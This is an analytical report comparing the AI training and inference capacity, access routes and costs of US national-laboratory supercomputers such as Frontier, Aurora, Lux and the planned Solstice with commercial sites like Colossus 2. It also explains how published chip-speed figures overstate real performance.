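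For El Capitan, the 8-bit calculation gives the same result as the BF16 one, because an MI300A also doubles its speed at 8 bits. For Frontier, it gives only 7,600. The lower figure is the better guide for anyone moving a training run from a commercial cluster, since Epoch AI believes most frontier training runs now use FP8. A team that would have used BF16 anyway can use the higher figure.

### How published figures exaggerate

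Chip makers often quote speeds "with sparsity". Some chips can skip half the multiplications in a matrix if two of every four neighbouring weights are zero, and the makers count the skipped operations as if the chip had done them. AMD lists the MI300A at 1,961 teraflop/s in BF16 with sparsity, twice the ordinary figure. Nvidia lists the H100 at 3,958 teraflop/s in FP8 with sparsity, which Epoch AI halves to get the divisor in its formula. Most models do not have zeros in the required pattern, so buyers should halve these speeds too.

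Low precision can inflate a figure further. Minerva, a small AI machine at Argonne, has eight nodes with eight B200s each. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Supercomputing Resources* lists each node at 144 petaflop/s (thousand trillion FLOP/s) in FP4 and 72 in FP8. The eight nodes together would have 1.15 exaflop/s in FP4, which sounds close to Frontier's Linpack score.

At 72 petaflop/s per node in FP8, each chip would deliver 9 petaflop/s, but Epoch AI's figures for similar chips in Colossus 2 imply about 5, so Argonne's numbers almost certainly include sparsity. Halving the FP4 figure three times, first to remove sparsity and then to convert to FP8 and BF16, leaves 18 petaflop/s per node. Minerva then has 0.14 exaflop/s in BF16, or about 146 H100-equivalents, roughly a hundredth of Frontier's total. An "AI exaflops" figure announced without its precision can therefore be eight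 times too high for someone who plans to train in BF16.

GPU counts can also mislead. Lockwood points out that Oak Ridge counts each half of an MI250X as a GPU, while AMD counts the whole package. Frontier therefore has either 78,848 GPUs or 39,424, and multiplying the larger number by AMD's 383 teraflop/s doubles the machine's calculated speed. Aurora's GPUs also have two halves, which Intel calls stacks or tiles. One tile alone reached 273 teraflop/s in BF16, but all twelve in a node reached only 81 percent of twelve times that, so it is safer to start from the speed of a full node.

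Nvidia's names are ambiguous too. A GB200 "superchip" contains two B200 GPUs, but people who mention 50,000 GB200 chips usually mean 50,000 GPUs, according to Epoch AI. SpaceX's stock market filing lists about 110,000 "GB200 processors" and 210 megawatts for the first part of Colossus 2. That is 1.9 kilowatts per processor, which is about right for one B200 and its share of the server but too low for two.

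### How large the commercial sites are

Companies seldom publish full specifications, so Epoch AI estimates them. Its researchers count the cooling units in satellite photographs, calculate how much heat these can remove, and infer how much power the site's computers can draw. If they do not know which chips a site has, they assume the types its owner had recently been buying. About 80 percent of the power estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

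The evidence for Colossus 2 is unusually good because SpaceX's filing gives chip counts. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* starts from 210 megawatts for the first 110,000 chips and adds 14 percent for other computing equipment, for a total of 239 megawatts of IT power (the power available to the computing hardware, excluding cooling). SpaceXAI added 110,000 chips by April 2026 and another 220,000 by June, bringing the site to an estimated 946 megawatts, which was still Epoch AI's estimate in September.

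In early November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked New Carlisle, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, first with 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2 has since expanded again, and Epoch AI now estimates its capacity at 1,246 megawatts and 1.475 million H100-equivalents. This is roughly 580,000 GPUs at the earlier ratio of about 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip.

Power is only a rough guide to computing capacity. Amazon's New Carlisle site can draw a quarter more power than Stargate Abilene but has a fifth less computing capacity, at 818,000 H100-equivalents. New Carlisle uses Amazon's own Trainium chips, while Abilene uses recent Nvidia chips. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* lists 302,400 B300s and some other chips at Abilene as of 1 November.

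El Capitan is efficient by this measure, with around 1,270 H100-equivalents per megawatt of peak power, compared with about 1,180 per megawatt of IT power at Colossus 2. But Frontier, Aurora and El Capitan together have only about 89,000 H100-equivalents, 6 percent as many as Colossus 2. Their combined power in the TOP500 list is 93 megawatts, compared with 15,700 megawatts for the 99 commercial and other AI sites in Epoch AI's data. Epoch AI thinks it has found only about half the world's AI computing capacity.

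However, one job cannot necessarily use a whole site. Anthropic and the coding company Cursor share Colossus 2 with SpaceXAI. Epoch AI also counts buildings up to about 10 kilometres apart as one data centre, even if no network joins them. An outside customer would normally rent a small part of such a site, so the size advantage matters mainly to the few companies that can take over most of one.

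The advantage is easiest to see in the time a training run would take. These estimates assume that the run has the whole machine, uses BF16 and reaches 40 percent utilisation:

| Training run | Frontier | Aurora | El Capitan | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining up to Kimi K2.5 (5.9 × 10^24 FLOP) | 11 days | 6 days | 4 days | 3 hours |
| GPT-4 (2.1 × 10^25 FLOP) | 40 days | 22 days | 13 days | 10 hours |
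| Grok 4 (5 × 10^26 FLOP) | 2.6 years | 1.4 years | 11 months | 10 days |

On paper, any of the laboratory machines could repeat the pretraining of a strong open-weight model in less than two weeks. Repeating Grok 4 would take Frontier longer than a generation of AI chips remains the most advanced. In practice, no single project gets all of Frontier for 11 uninterrupted days, and 40 percent utilisation may be optimistic because fewer people write AI software for this hardware.

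### How the gap grew

The gap is fairly recent. In 2019, the leading AI supercomputer was Summit, another Oak Ridge machine. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* uses public data on about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025. Each system had AI chips and, when it started running, at least 1 percent of the leading system's performance. Its growth rates come from the 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest in 16-bit arithmetic when they started running.

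The performance of these leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year. About half of the growth came from using more chips and half from using faster ones, with each contributing a factor of 1.6 a year. Power needs doubled every year, and hardware costs grew almost as fast. The leading company systems grew 2.7-fold a year and the leading public ones 1.9-fold. At those rates, if a company system and a public system started with equal performance, the company system would be almost six times as fast after five years. Companies' share of the total performance in the data rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025, while the public share fell below 20 percent.

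Because the survey's coverage is low, the direction of these trends is probably more reliable than the exact shares. The survey's performance figures are theoretical peaks, which do not show how well a machine would train a large model. Some of the early leaders were scientific machines that nobody used for large training runs.

Growth among the largest systems has since sped up. Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceXAI sites have all held the record in that time. This rate is not strictly comparable with the survey's, because the survey follows the ten fastest systems and Epoch AI follows only the record holder. But if the first Colossus had grown at the survey's rate from March 2025, it would now have about two thirds of the capacity of Colossus 2.

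According to the survey, El Capitan had 22 percent of Colossus's performance in March 2025. It now has 3 percent of the performance of Colossus 2. The gap widened because companies enlarge their sites every few months, whereas a laboratory supercomputer mostly keeps the chips it started with. Frontier's Linpack score rose from 1.102 exaflop/s in 2022 to 1.353 in 2025, which is a good improvement for an existing machine but less than Colossus 2 gained in a typical month of 2026. DOE adds most of its capacity by installing new systems, such as Lux at Oak Ridge.

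### How many nodes hold a trillion-parameter model

For running a finished model, the total size of the machine matters much less. Kimi K2.7 Code, the trillion-parameter model from the earlier calculations, takes up about 600 GB in its published 4-bit form, 1 TB at 8 bits and 2 TB at 16. A few nodes of any of the three machines can hold it:

| | Published 4-bit form | 8-bit weights | 16-bit weights |
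|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier, 512 GB per node | 2 nodes | 3 nodes | 5 nodes |
| Aurora, 768 GB per node | 1 node | 2 nodes | 3 nodes |
| El Capitan, 512 GB per node | 2 nodes | 3 nodes | 5 nodes |

These minimums include some room for the cache. Four Frontier nodes, for example, have 2,048 GB, which the 16-bit weights would fill, leaving none for the cache. A sixth node would make the model easier to divide, because the model's 384 experts per layer split evenly among 48 GPUs but not among 40. El Capitan needs a little more memory than its figures suggest, because the operating system and ordinary programs share memory with the GPUs.

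On Aurora, a single node would have 168 GB left after loading the 4-bit weights, enough for at most nine tasks at the model's full context length with a 16-bit cache. But some inference software splits each layer by attention head, and the model's 64 heads do not divide evenly among the node's six GPUs. Using only four of the GPUs would provide only 512 GB, too little for the model, so a team with such software would need a second node.

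The GPUs in Frontier and Aurora lack FP8 support, but they can still store weights at 4 or 8 bits and convert each block to BF16 just before multiplying. This saves memory and speeds up text generation because the GPU fetches fewer bytes, though the multiplication itself is no faster. The conversion needs chip-specific code, and a team that cannot find or write it has to expand the whole model to 16 bits, which on Frontier raises the minimum from two nodes to five.

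A 16-bit copy of the model on five nodes would take up only 0.05 percent of Frontier, which could hold more than 1,900 such copies. Full fine-tuning needs 16 TB for its data structures, so it would take at least 32 nodes on Frontier or El Capitan, or 21 on Aurora. Communication is the larger burden. A commercial rack of 72 B200s could hold six 16-bit copies, with fast links between all its GPUs. On Frontier, a single copy spans several nodes, which have to exchange data over a much slower interconnect for every token the model processes or generates.

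## The AI systems built with industry at Oak Ridge and Argonne

According to *DOE to Build Nine New Supercomputers at National Labs* (Zhang, 2025), DOE announced nine new supercomputers at three national laboratories in one week of October 2025. The four that matter most for frontier-scale AI are Lux and Discovery at Oak Ridge, and Equinox and Solstice at Argonne. DOE promised Lux and Equinox for 2026, while Discovery was always planned for 2028. Only Lux has clearly started operating.

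| | Lux | Equinox | Solstice | Discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Oak Ridge | Argonne | Argonne | Oak Ridge |
| Companies | AMD, HPE | Nvidia, Oracle | Nvidia, Oracle | HPE, AMD |
| GPUs | over 4,000 AMD MI355X | 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell | 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell | AMD MI430X, number unknown |
| Date promised in October 2025 | early 2026 | 2026 | none | 2028 |
| Latest known status | running since autumn 2026 | in planning, June 2026 | in planning, June 2026 | still due in 2028 |
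| BF16 peak, exaflop/s | about 10 | about 25 | about 250 | unknown |

The BF16 peaks are estimates.

### When Lux opened

DOE planned to deploy Lux in early 2026, according to its *Energy Department Announces New Public-Private Partnership Model, Two Supercomputers* (2025). DOE missed that date, and in early June OLCF still described the machine in the future tense. In July, AMD described Lux as under construction and expected funded projects to start in October.

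By 14 October, OLCF had put a Lux user guide online, with instructions for submitting jobs and requesting GPUs. On 16 November, Lux entered the TOP500 in 14th place with 220.79 petaflop/s, but this alone does not show that it had opened, since engineers usually run Linpack before general users get access. On 20 November, *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (Amir, 2026) reported that Lux was live. The first users therefore probably got access between mid-October and 20 November, at least half a year late. The exact day is unclear, and on 22 November OLCF's home page still had the headline "Lux is Coming!" and gave October as the opening date.

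OLCF now calls Lux an "SI+HPC" system, where SI stands for "super intelligence" and HPC for high-performance computing. In June, OLCF used "AI+HPC" on the same page.

### Lux and Frontier at the same precision

Lux's Linpack score is 16 percent of Frontier's, which makes it look like a much smaller machine. The gap is far narrower in AI arithmetic. OLCF rates each MI355X at 5 petaflop/s in FP8. Epoch AI's data imply about the same speed for Nvidia's comparable chips, so the rating probably does not include sparsity. If the MI355X runs BF16 at half its FP8 speed, as AMD's MI300A does, the whole machine has

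$$4{,}000 \text{ GPUs} \times 2.5 \times 10^{15} \text{ FLOP/s} = 1.0 \times 10^{19} \text{ FLOP/s}$$

This is 10 exaflop/s, or about 10,100 H100-equivalents. Frontier has 15.1 exaflop/s.

| | Lux | Frontier | Lux as a share of Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs (AMD packages) | about 4,000 | 39,424 | 10% |
| FP64 peak, exaflop/s | 0.317 | 2.056 | 15% |
| Linpack, exaflop/s | 0.221 | 1.353 | 16% |
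| BF16 peak, exaflop/s | 10 | 15.1 | 66% |
| Fastest 8-bit format, exaflop/s | 20 (FP8) | 15.1 (INT8) | 132% |
| GPU memory, petabytes | 1.1 | 5.0 | 22% |
| Memory speed, petabytes per second | 32 | 126 | 25% |

This is mostly because AMD's MI355X does 64-bit arithmetic only about one and a half times as fast as the MI250X in Frontier, but BF16 arithmetic six and a half times as fast. The MI355X also supports FP8, so a training run that can use that format would have a higher peak speed on Lux than on all of Frontier.

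Lux's advantage is smaller for generating text, which depends mostly on memory speed. Each MI250X in Frontier reads 3.2 TB per second, according to OLCF's guide, and each MI355X in Lux reads 8 TB per second, two and a half times as much. Frontier has ten times as many GPUs, so in principle the whole machine could generate about four times as much text as Lux. But no single project gets the whole machine, and software for spreading a model over many nodes takes effort to set up.

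For most teams, the size of a node matters more than these totals. A Lux node has eight GPUs with 288 GB each, or 2.3 TB in all. Kimi K2.7 Code, the trillion-parameter example model, fits on one Lux node even at 16 bits but needs five nodes on Frontier. In its published 4-bit form, the model would leave about 1.7 TB free, enough for around 90 tasks at full context length with a 16-bit cache. Its 64 attention heads and 384 experts per layer also divide evenly among eight GPUs. Full fine-tuning involves 16 TB of training state, so it would need at least seven Lux nodes, compared with 32 Frontier nodes. Realistically it would need a few more Lux nodes, because seven would leave almost no memory for anything else.

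Communication between nodes is harder to judge. Each Lux GPU has its own 400-gigabit network connection, so a node can send 400 GB per second, four times as much as a Frontier node. But a Lux node also does BF16 arithmetic 13 times as fast, so it can use up its data much sooner. Whether this slows a training run depends on how much of the traffic the team can keep inside a node.

Lux also shares a file system with Frontier. A group with time on both machines could, for example, simulate turbulence on Frontier and train a model on the results with Lux without copying the data to another site. This is an advantage over a rented cluster for scientific AI, but it makes little difference to someone who only wants to test a downloaded language model.

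### Equinox and Solstice

Argonne's two machines, Equinox and Solstice, would be much larger. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* (2025) set out a three-stage plan. Oracle, a cloud computing provider, would immediately give DOE researchers access to Nvidia chips it already had. Argonne would begin construction for Equinox at once and receive it in 2026. Solstice would follow at an unspecified date. DBTA's *NVIDIA and Oracle Collaborate on US Department of Energy's Largest AI Supercomputer* narrowed the date for Equinox to the first half of 2026.

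At the end of June 2026, as that half-year closed, Argonne National Laboratory's *Next-Generation AI Systems* still described both machines as "in the planning stages". The page may have been out of date, as OLCF's home page was in November. But Argonne would have had strong reason to mention a new 10,000-GPU machine if it were in place, and the same page lists Aurora and the older Polaris as current systems, so Equinox had almost certainly not opened by then. Its progress since is unclear, and a team that wants to use it should ask Argonne for a date before planning around it.

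Some of the other open questions have partial answers:

- **Site.** Both machines will stand on the Argonne campus, and Equinox will go into the existing building of the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility.
- **Power.** DOE gave no figure. At Colossus 2, the first 110,000 Blackwell chips and the equipment around them draw an estimated 239 megawatts. At the same rate Equinox would need about 22 megawatts and Solstice about 217, not counting cooling.
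- **Funding.** DOE speaks of "shared investments" by government and industry, without amounts.
- **Operator.** DOE and Argonne did not name one when they announced the machines. Lockwood thought that Oracle would install Equinox as a private region of its cloud inside Argonne's data centre, but he offered this only as a guess.

The power estimate may explain why Solstice has no date. Equinox would draw less than Aurora, which peaks at 38.7 megawatts, so an existing building could plausibly supply enough power. Solstice would need more than five times Aurora's power, and very likely a new building and grid connection. By the time those are ready, Nvidia may well be selling a newer generation than Blackwell, so the final machine could differ from the one announced.

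DBTA also reports Nvidia's figure of 2,200 exaflop/s of "AI performance" for Solstice and Equinox combined, or 20 petaflop/s for each of their 110,000 GPUs. That is close to the rating of the GPUs in Argonne's Minerva, so it is almost certainly also an FP4 figure with sparsity. Dividing the total by eight, as for Minerva, gives 275 exaflop/s in BF16. Solstice would account for 250 exaflop/s of this, or about 253,000 H100-equivalents, and Equinox for 25 exaflop/s. Equinox would therefore fall between Frontier and Aurora in BF16 speed, with far fewer GPUs than either.

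Solstice would train large models much faster than any machine DOE has now. At 40 percent utilisation in BF16, it could repeat the training of Grok 4 in about two months, whereas El Capitan would need 11 months. But it would have only a sixth of the computing capacity that Colossus 2 has today. If the largest training runs have kept growing at the rate Epoch AI measured, one would now take Solstice more than a year and a half. Even DOE's most ambitious plan would therefore give researchers a machine able to train last year's frontier models, and it has no delivery date.

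### How a partnership differs from an ordinary purchase

DOE is buying Discovery in the ordinary way, in which companies compete for the contract and the winner builds the machine to the laboratory's requirements. OLCF expects it to outperform Frontier significantly in every part of the system. HPE will build it with AMD's MI430X GPUs and a new generation of AMD processors, all still in development when DOE announced the machine. AMD emphasises the GPU's full 64-bit precision, so Discovery should serve simulation as well as AI. OLCF (2026) reports that at its user meeting in June 2026, staff and researchers were already working on the first nine projects that will run on Discovery.

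In the partnership model, a company pays part of the cost and gets to use part of the machine. AMD is investing in Lux alongside DOE, and OLCF operates it for DOE. Half of the available time goes to the Genesis Mission, DOE's national programme for AI in science, and the other half to paying users. AMD will use some of the paid half to develop and test its products, and can offer some to its own public or private partners. Lockwood understands that AMD buys its time from Oak Ridge on a cost-recovery basis, which would mean paying roughly what the time costs the laboratory to provide. It is unclear who legally owns the hardware.

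The half of Lux reserved for Genesis provides less computing than the machine's GPU count suggests. OLCF expects the whole machine to supply 3.5 million node-hours a year, equivalent to 400 nodes running continuously. Lux has a little over 500 nodes, so the total excludes about a fifth of its theoretical time, presumably because of maintenance and other losses. The Genesis half is equivalent to 200 nodes, or 1,600 GPUs, running all year. That is about 4,000 H100-equivalents for all the Genesis projects on Lux together.

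The plan for Lux changed. Converge Digest's *HPE to Build Discovery Supercomputer and Lux AI Cluster for ORNL* described it as a cloud platform that many organisations would share, and listed Oracle among the developers. Lockwood noticed that all references to Oracle disappeared around early 2026. OLCF now describes Lux as a machine that the laboratory runs itself, with its own file system and the same level of security controls as Frontier. This is probably good for users, because the laboratory has run large shared machines for two decades. But Lux, the first example of the partnership model, is therefore a poor basis for predicting how Argonne's machines will work if Oracle keeps a larger role there.

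The main selling point of these partnerships is speed. DOE said they would cut the time to set up a supercomputer "from years to months". Despite a delay, Lux took just under 13 months from its announcement to its first TOP500 entry. That is less than half as long as Discovery, which DOE announced on the same day and which will take at least 26 months to arrive, possibly more than three years.

The partnership may not explain much of this. Lux uses GPUs that AMD was already selling and a standard HPE server, while Discovery has to wait for its chips. DOE could presumably have bought a 4,000-GPU cluster of existing hardware through an ordinary contract in about a year. Equinox is the better test because it follows the partnership model and also uses existing chips. It was still in planning eight months after DOE announced it. Companies that build for themselves are much faster than either.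 Between April and June 2026, SpaceXAI added 220,000 GPUs to Colossus 2, about 55 times as many as there are in Lux.

### What the Genesis Mission wants from these machines

President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025, a month after DOE announced the machines. It aims to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to Zhang (2026), *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*. The plan is to connect the national laboratories' computers, data and experimental facilities so that researchers can use them as one system. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *The Genesis Mission* lists Lux and Discovery among the core systems, along with the American Science Cloud, which OLCF leads. Argonne says Equinox and Solstice will also support the mission.

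The programme has grown quickly. *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026) reports that in July 2026 DOE named the first 278 projects it would fund, and the White House put the federal commitments at more than $5 billion. The programme's consortium had more than 340 members by then, including 157 companies and 142 universities. The White House also published a list of national challenges for participants, including finding the causes of chronic disease, improving the power grid with detailed computer models, and building laboratories in which AI runs the experiments. Two others are more military: detecting biological threats early and tracing their source, and designing weapons systems faster.

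These priorities matter to anyone who wants to study frontier-scale models on Lux without paying. A project that tests whether a model could help someone make a pathogen clearly fits the challenge on biological threats. A study of whether models deceive their users would be harder to justify, even if it needed the same number of GPUs. A chemistry group that wants to fine-tune an open-weight model on its own data would probably have the strongest case, because the programme is meant to speed up research with AI.

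DOE wants frontier models of its own, and said when it announced Equinox and Solstice that researchers will use them to train new frontier and reasoning models for open science. (A reasoning model works through intermediate steps before it answers.) Training such a model would take months on a large share of Solstice, and hundreds of smaller projects could not use that share in the meantime. DOE has not said how it would choose between them. Aurora and Frontier have an established peer-review process for awarding time, but nobody has announced an equivalent for the Argonne partnership machines.

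### Money and control

Supporters argue that the partnerships give scientists modern AI hardware sooner than the government could provide it alone. The Secretary of Energy, Chris Wright, said they bring new capacity online "faster than ever before". Without Lux, for example, Oak Ridge's largest machine until 2028 would be Frontier, which dates from 2022 and lacks FP8. Argonne's director, Paul Kearns, points to plans to connect the new machines to the laboratory's experimental facilities, such as the Advanced Photon Source, which produces very bright X-rays. According to Zhang, his colleague Michael Papka expects AI to find patterns in data from these facilities that people could not detect by hand.

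The finances are harder to defend, mainly because little about them is public. DOE mentions more than $1 billion of public and private investment in Lux and Discovery together. Roach (2026), in *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*, describes the two machines as parts of a single $1 billion deal. Neither figure shows how much AMD contributed. When Zhang asked the laboratories how they and their partners were dividing the costs, the laboratories' spokespeople gave no further details.

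A rough estimate suggests the partnership accounts for little of the billion. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* put the hardware of the first Colossus, with its 200,000 chips, at $7 billion, or $35,000 per chip. At that price, Lux's hardware would cost about $140 million, and most of the rest would presumably go to Discovery, which DOE is buying in the ordinary way. Solstice's hardware alone would cost $3.5 billion, more than two thirds of all the federal money the White House had announced for Genesis by July. Lockwood's question of who is paying for Solstice is therefore a serious one. DOE would have to find the money in its budget, while Nvidia and Oracle would presumably expect a large share of the computing time in return for paying.

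Zhang's 2026 article mentions reports that DOE's science office is diverting research funds to the Genesis mission. Darío Gil, the under secretary who leads both the office and the mission, rejects those reports. Such a diversion would also make the new machines less valuable, because a research group that can't pay its staff has little use for a GPU cluster.

AMD's control over Lux is limited because OLCF, part of a government laboratory, runs the machine and DOE chooses the Genesis projects. But AMD can decide who gets some of the paid time. It also invites teams with Genesis funding to bring it their models and data problems, and offers to help turn them into "repeatable success stories". Many teams will need this help, since most AI software was written for Nvidia chips. However, AMD has an interest in projects that make its hardware look good, and these may not be the ones with the most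 scientific value.

Nvidia could gain similar influence at Argonne. DOE's announcement names two Nvidia products, Megatron-Core for training models and TensorRT for running them, as the software for Equinox and Solstice. A group that builds its code around these tools would have to rewrite much of it to move to Lux or Aurora. DOE is less dependent on any one supplier because its machines use chips from AMD, Intel and Nvidia, but this means researchers have to support several kinds of hardware.

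Selling half of Lux's time seems to conflict with the rule that a user facility must not compete with what private companies already offer. OLCF's answer seems to be that Lux is unique. It advertises that no other system offers GPUs on this scale without a long-term reservation. That is a bold claim, because many companies rent out GPUs, but few of them would let a customer take over 3,200 for just a couple of weeks.

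## Getting time on a machine, and what it costs

A team that intends to publish its results can use Frontier or Aurora for free if it wins an allocation, which is an award of computing time. DOE makes large awards once a year and small ones year-round. Everyone else has to pay a laboratory or a cloud company.

| Route | When to apply | Shortest wait before work starts | Usual size |
|---|---|---|---|
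| INCITE | April to June | 6 to 7 months | 500,000 to 2 million node-hours |
| ALCC | November to January | 5 months | up to 2 million node-hours |
| APEX (Argonne, AI only) | by 27 February in 2026 | 2 months | varies |
| Discretionary time, Oak Ridge | any time | several weeks for a new team | 15,000 to 20,000 node-hours |
| Discretionary time, Argonne | any time | varies | varies, for 3 to 6 months |
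| Paid time on Lux | any time | start in any month | at least 175,000 node-hours per six months |
| Renting from a cloud company | any time | none, if chips are free | any |

### The two yearly competitions

INCITE, which distributes up to 60 percent of the time on Frontier and Aurora, is open to researchers from any country, including those at companies. It accepted proposals for 2027 from 8 April to 15 June 2026 and planned to announce the winners in November, as it had the year before. If it keeps to this calendar, a team that decides today to apply could start work in January 2028.

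Panels of scientists judge the proposals over about four months, and the two facilities check whether each team's software is ready for the machine. The potential impact of the research counts most. OLCF reports that 75 of 143 proposals, just over half, won time for 2026. But applicants need benchmark results from the machine they want to use, so newcomers usually have to get a smaller award first.

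A typical INCITE award is between 500,000 and 2 million node-hours. At 40 percent utilisation in BF16, 2 million node-hours on Frontier provide 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP, about three quarters of the compute Moonshot used for pretraining up to Kimi K2.5. The same number of node-hours on Aurora would more than cover that pretraining. These awards are far too big for testing a model. Evaluating a model on 10,000 agent tasks takes about 20,000 H100-hours if the contexts are long and utilisation is only 3 percent, or about 13,000 node-hours on Frontier. INCITE steers applicants with such small needs to other programmes.

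ALCC, the ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge, runs from July to June. The Department of Energy's *Call for Proposals* for 2026–27 offered 20 million node-hours on Frontier and 16 million on Aurora, and its *ALCC Allocation Request Cap* limits each project to 2 million on either machine. In the previous round, the Department of Energy (2025) gave 56 projects more than 38 million node-hours, an average of about 680,000 each. According to the department's *Proposal Submission Information*, applications for the current year closed on 26 January 2026 and applicants were to hear by 29 May. The next deadline is probably in late January 2027.

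INCITE selects projects for their scientific impact in any field, whereas ALCC gives more weight to DOE's needs. DOE programme managers and outside experts review ALCC proposals. ALCC favours risky research related to DOE's mission, work that responds to national emergencies, and projects that bring new people to the machines. A team studying the safety of AI models could make a case under any of these criteria, but if its work has no connection to energy or national security, it would probably have to rely on bringing in new people.

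ALCC also takes back some of projects' unused time, on 1 November 2026 and 1 March 2027 in the 2026–27 cycle. This is sensible for simulations, which a team can run at any time, but an evaluation team saving its hours for a model due in April could lose some of them in March.

### Smaller awards

Each facility's director can give out some time without a yearly competition. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility sets aside about 10 percent of Frontier for this and typically awards 15,000 to 20,000 node-hours for up to a year. An award of 15,000 node-hours is equivalent to about 23,000 H100-hours, which would just cover the 10,000-task evaluation, even with the pessimistic assumptions about context and utilisation. These discretionary projects have medium priority, while INCITE and ALCC projects have high priority.

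Argonne's version usually lasts three to six months, according to the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Director's Discretionary Allocation Program*. Both facilities intend this time mainly for teams preparing to apply for a larger award, so an evaluator with no such plans may find it harder to justify the request. Argonne also wants evidence that the project needs a machine of this class.

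The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility has a separate programme for new uses of AI in science, the *AI Program for EXploration (APEX)*. It gives teams two years of computing time, a staff collaborator and a postdoctoral researcher funded by the facility. In 2026, applicants got decisions one month after the deadline, and those accepted started work a month later. This shows that a laboratory can review AI projects much faster than INCITE does. But APEX is for scientists who want to apply AI to their own field, so a study of how a language model behaves would qualify only if the applicants could present it as that kind of work.

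### The American Science Cloud

DOE is also building the American Science Cloud, a platform that would let researchers use data, AI models and computers at many DOE laboratories through one account. According to the American Science Cloud's answers to early users, an account gives access only to resources that a facility has already allocated to its holder. A team would still have to win time on Frontier, but could then submit its jobs remotely and in much the same way as on Aurora.

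The more interesting part for evaluators is a gateway to trained models. *Intro to AmSC for HEP* (Childers, 2026) described it in May as offering companies' models as well as recent open-weight models that DOE's computing centres run themselves. A team could send its test questions to several models through one interface, without copying weights or reserving nodes. Only DOE laboratories had access then, so a university group would have needed a collaborator at one of them.

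The platform's future is less certain than that of the yearly programmes. Its first funding covered one year, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *The American Science Cloud for Transformational AI and Accelerated Discovery* gives 30 September 2026 as the project's end date. DOE probably intends to continue it, because AMD says Lux is designed to support it. Anyone planning an evaluation around the gateway would still need to check who can log in.

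### Buying time on Lux

Half of Lux's 3.5 million node-hours a year go to the Genesis Mission, which had 297 projects by October 2026, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). If all of them shared that half equally, each would get about 5,900 node-hours a year, equivalent to five or six GPUs running continuously.

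A paying customer has to buy at least 175,000 node-hours for every six months. OLCF says this would cover, for example, about 40 nodes running the whole time or 400 nodes for eighteen days. Projects can start in any month and last from six months to five years. The paid half provides 875,000 node-hours every six months, enough for only five customers who buy the minimum, and fewer once AMD has taken its share.

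With eight GPUs per node, the minimum comes to 1.4 million GPU-hours, about 70 times what the 10,000-task evaluation needs. That much time would suit a company that fine-tunes large models all year, or a consortium of evaluators who could share it.

OLCF says customers pay the "DOE User Facility rate", without giving a figure. That rate has to recover the full cost, so it can be roughly estimated. Lux's hardware cost perhaps $140 million, assuming, as earlier, $35,000 per chip. Spread over five years and 28 million GPU-hours a year, that is $1.00 per GPU-hour. SemiAnalysis' *AMD Instinct MI355X* puts the power needed for each chip and its share of the surrounding equipment at 2.09 kilowatts. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity would add about 20 cents. Staff and maintenance at $7 million a year would add another 25 cents.

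The total is about $1.45 per GPU-hour, or $2 million for the minimum purchase. The electricity price and the staff budget are assumptions, and the hardware estimate comes from a different company's cluster, so the true rate could easily be a third higher or lower. It would be lower if DOE didn't charge customers for the part of the machine that AMD paid for.

### What the same chips cost in a cloud

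A SemiAnalysis cost model puts the MI355X at $1.50 an hour at hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, and $2.10 retail. The lower rate is probably closer to what the chip costs a hyperscaler than to what a customer pays. In a SemiAnalysis comparison of 5,184-GPU clusters, renting from a hyperscaler cost 26 percent more than renting from a well-rated specialist.

Advertised prices are higher. Spheron (2026), which rents out GPUs and so has an interest in the comparison, checked its competitors' listings in August. Vultr listed the MI355X at $2.29 an hour on one page and $2.65 on another, and customers had to pay for 48 months in advance. DigitalOcean listed it at $4.50 on one page and $11.19 on another, and offered it only as spot capacity, which a provider can take back when it needs the hardware. Oracle and Vultr made the chip generally available, and two other providers asked customers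 to contact their sales staff.

If the estimate for Lux is about right, the laboratory would charge less than any of these companies advertise, so a customer with enough work to fill the minimum purchase has reason to ask for a quote. The comparison doesn't matter for small jobs, because OLCF won't sell less than the minimum.

In 2023, Oak Ridge staff tested the clouds of Amazon, Microsoft and Google on scientific programs. The Next Platform's *Sky-High Hurdles, Clouded Judgements for IaaS at Exascale* (2023) reports that the staff estimated a node-hour cost about $40 in the cloud, 17 times the $2.35 it cost on Frontier. This ratio compares nodes rather than the work they do, and it uses list prices from 2023, but people still cite such ratios as a reason to use laboratory machines.

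Here is the same Frontier rate next to current prices, converted to H100-equivalents at BF16:

| | Dollars per GPU-hour | Dollars per H100-equivalent-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier (MI250X), 2023 estimate | 0.59 | 1.52 |
| Lux (MI355X), rough estimate | 1.45 | 0.57 |
| MI355X, SemiAnalysis retail rate | 2.10 | 0.83 |
| MI355X at Vultr, 48 months prepaid | 2.29 to 2.65 | 0.91 to 1.05 |
| MI355X at DigitalOcean, spot | 4.50 | 1.78 |

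Frontier is no longer a cheap way to do AI arithmetic. At the retail rate, a rented MI355X does the same amount of BF16 work for a little over half the price. Frontier still costs less than half as much as the MI355X for 64-bit arithmetic, where the newer chip has improved much less. These prices don't matter to a researcher who gets time on Frontier for free, but they should matter to DOE, because a simulation could have made better use of every node-hour it gives to an AI project.

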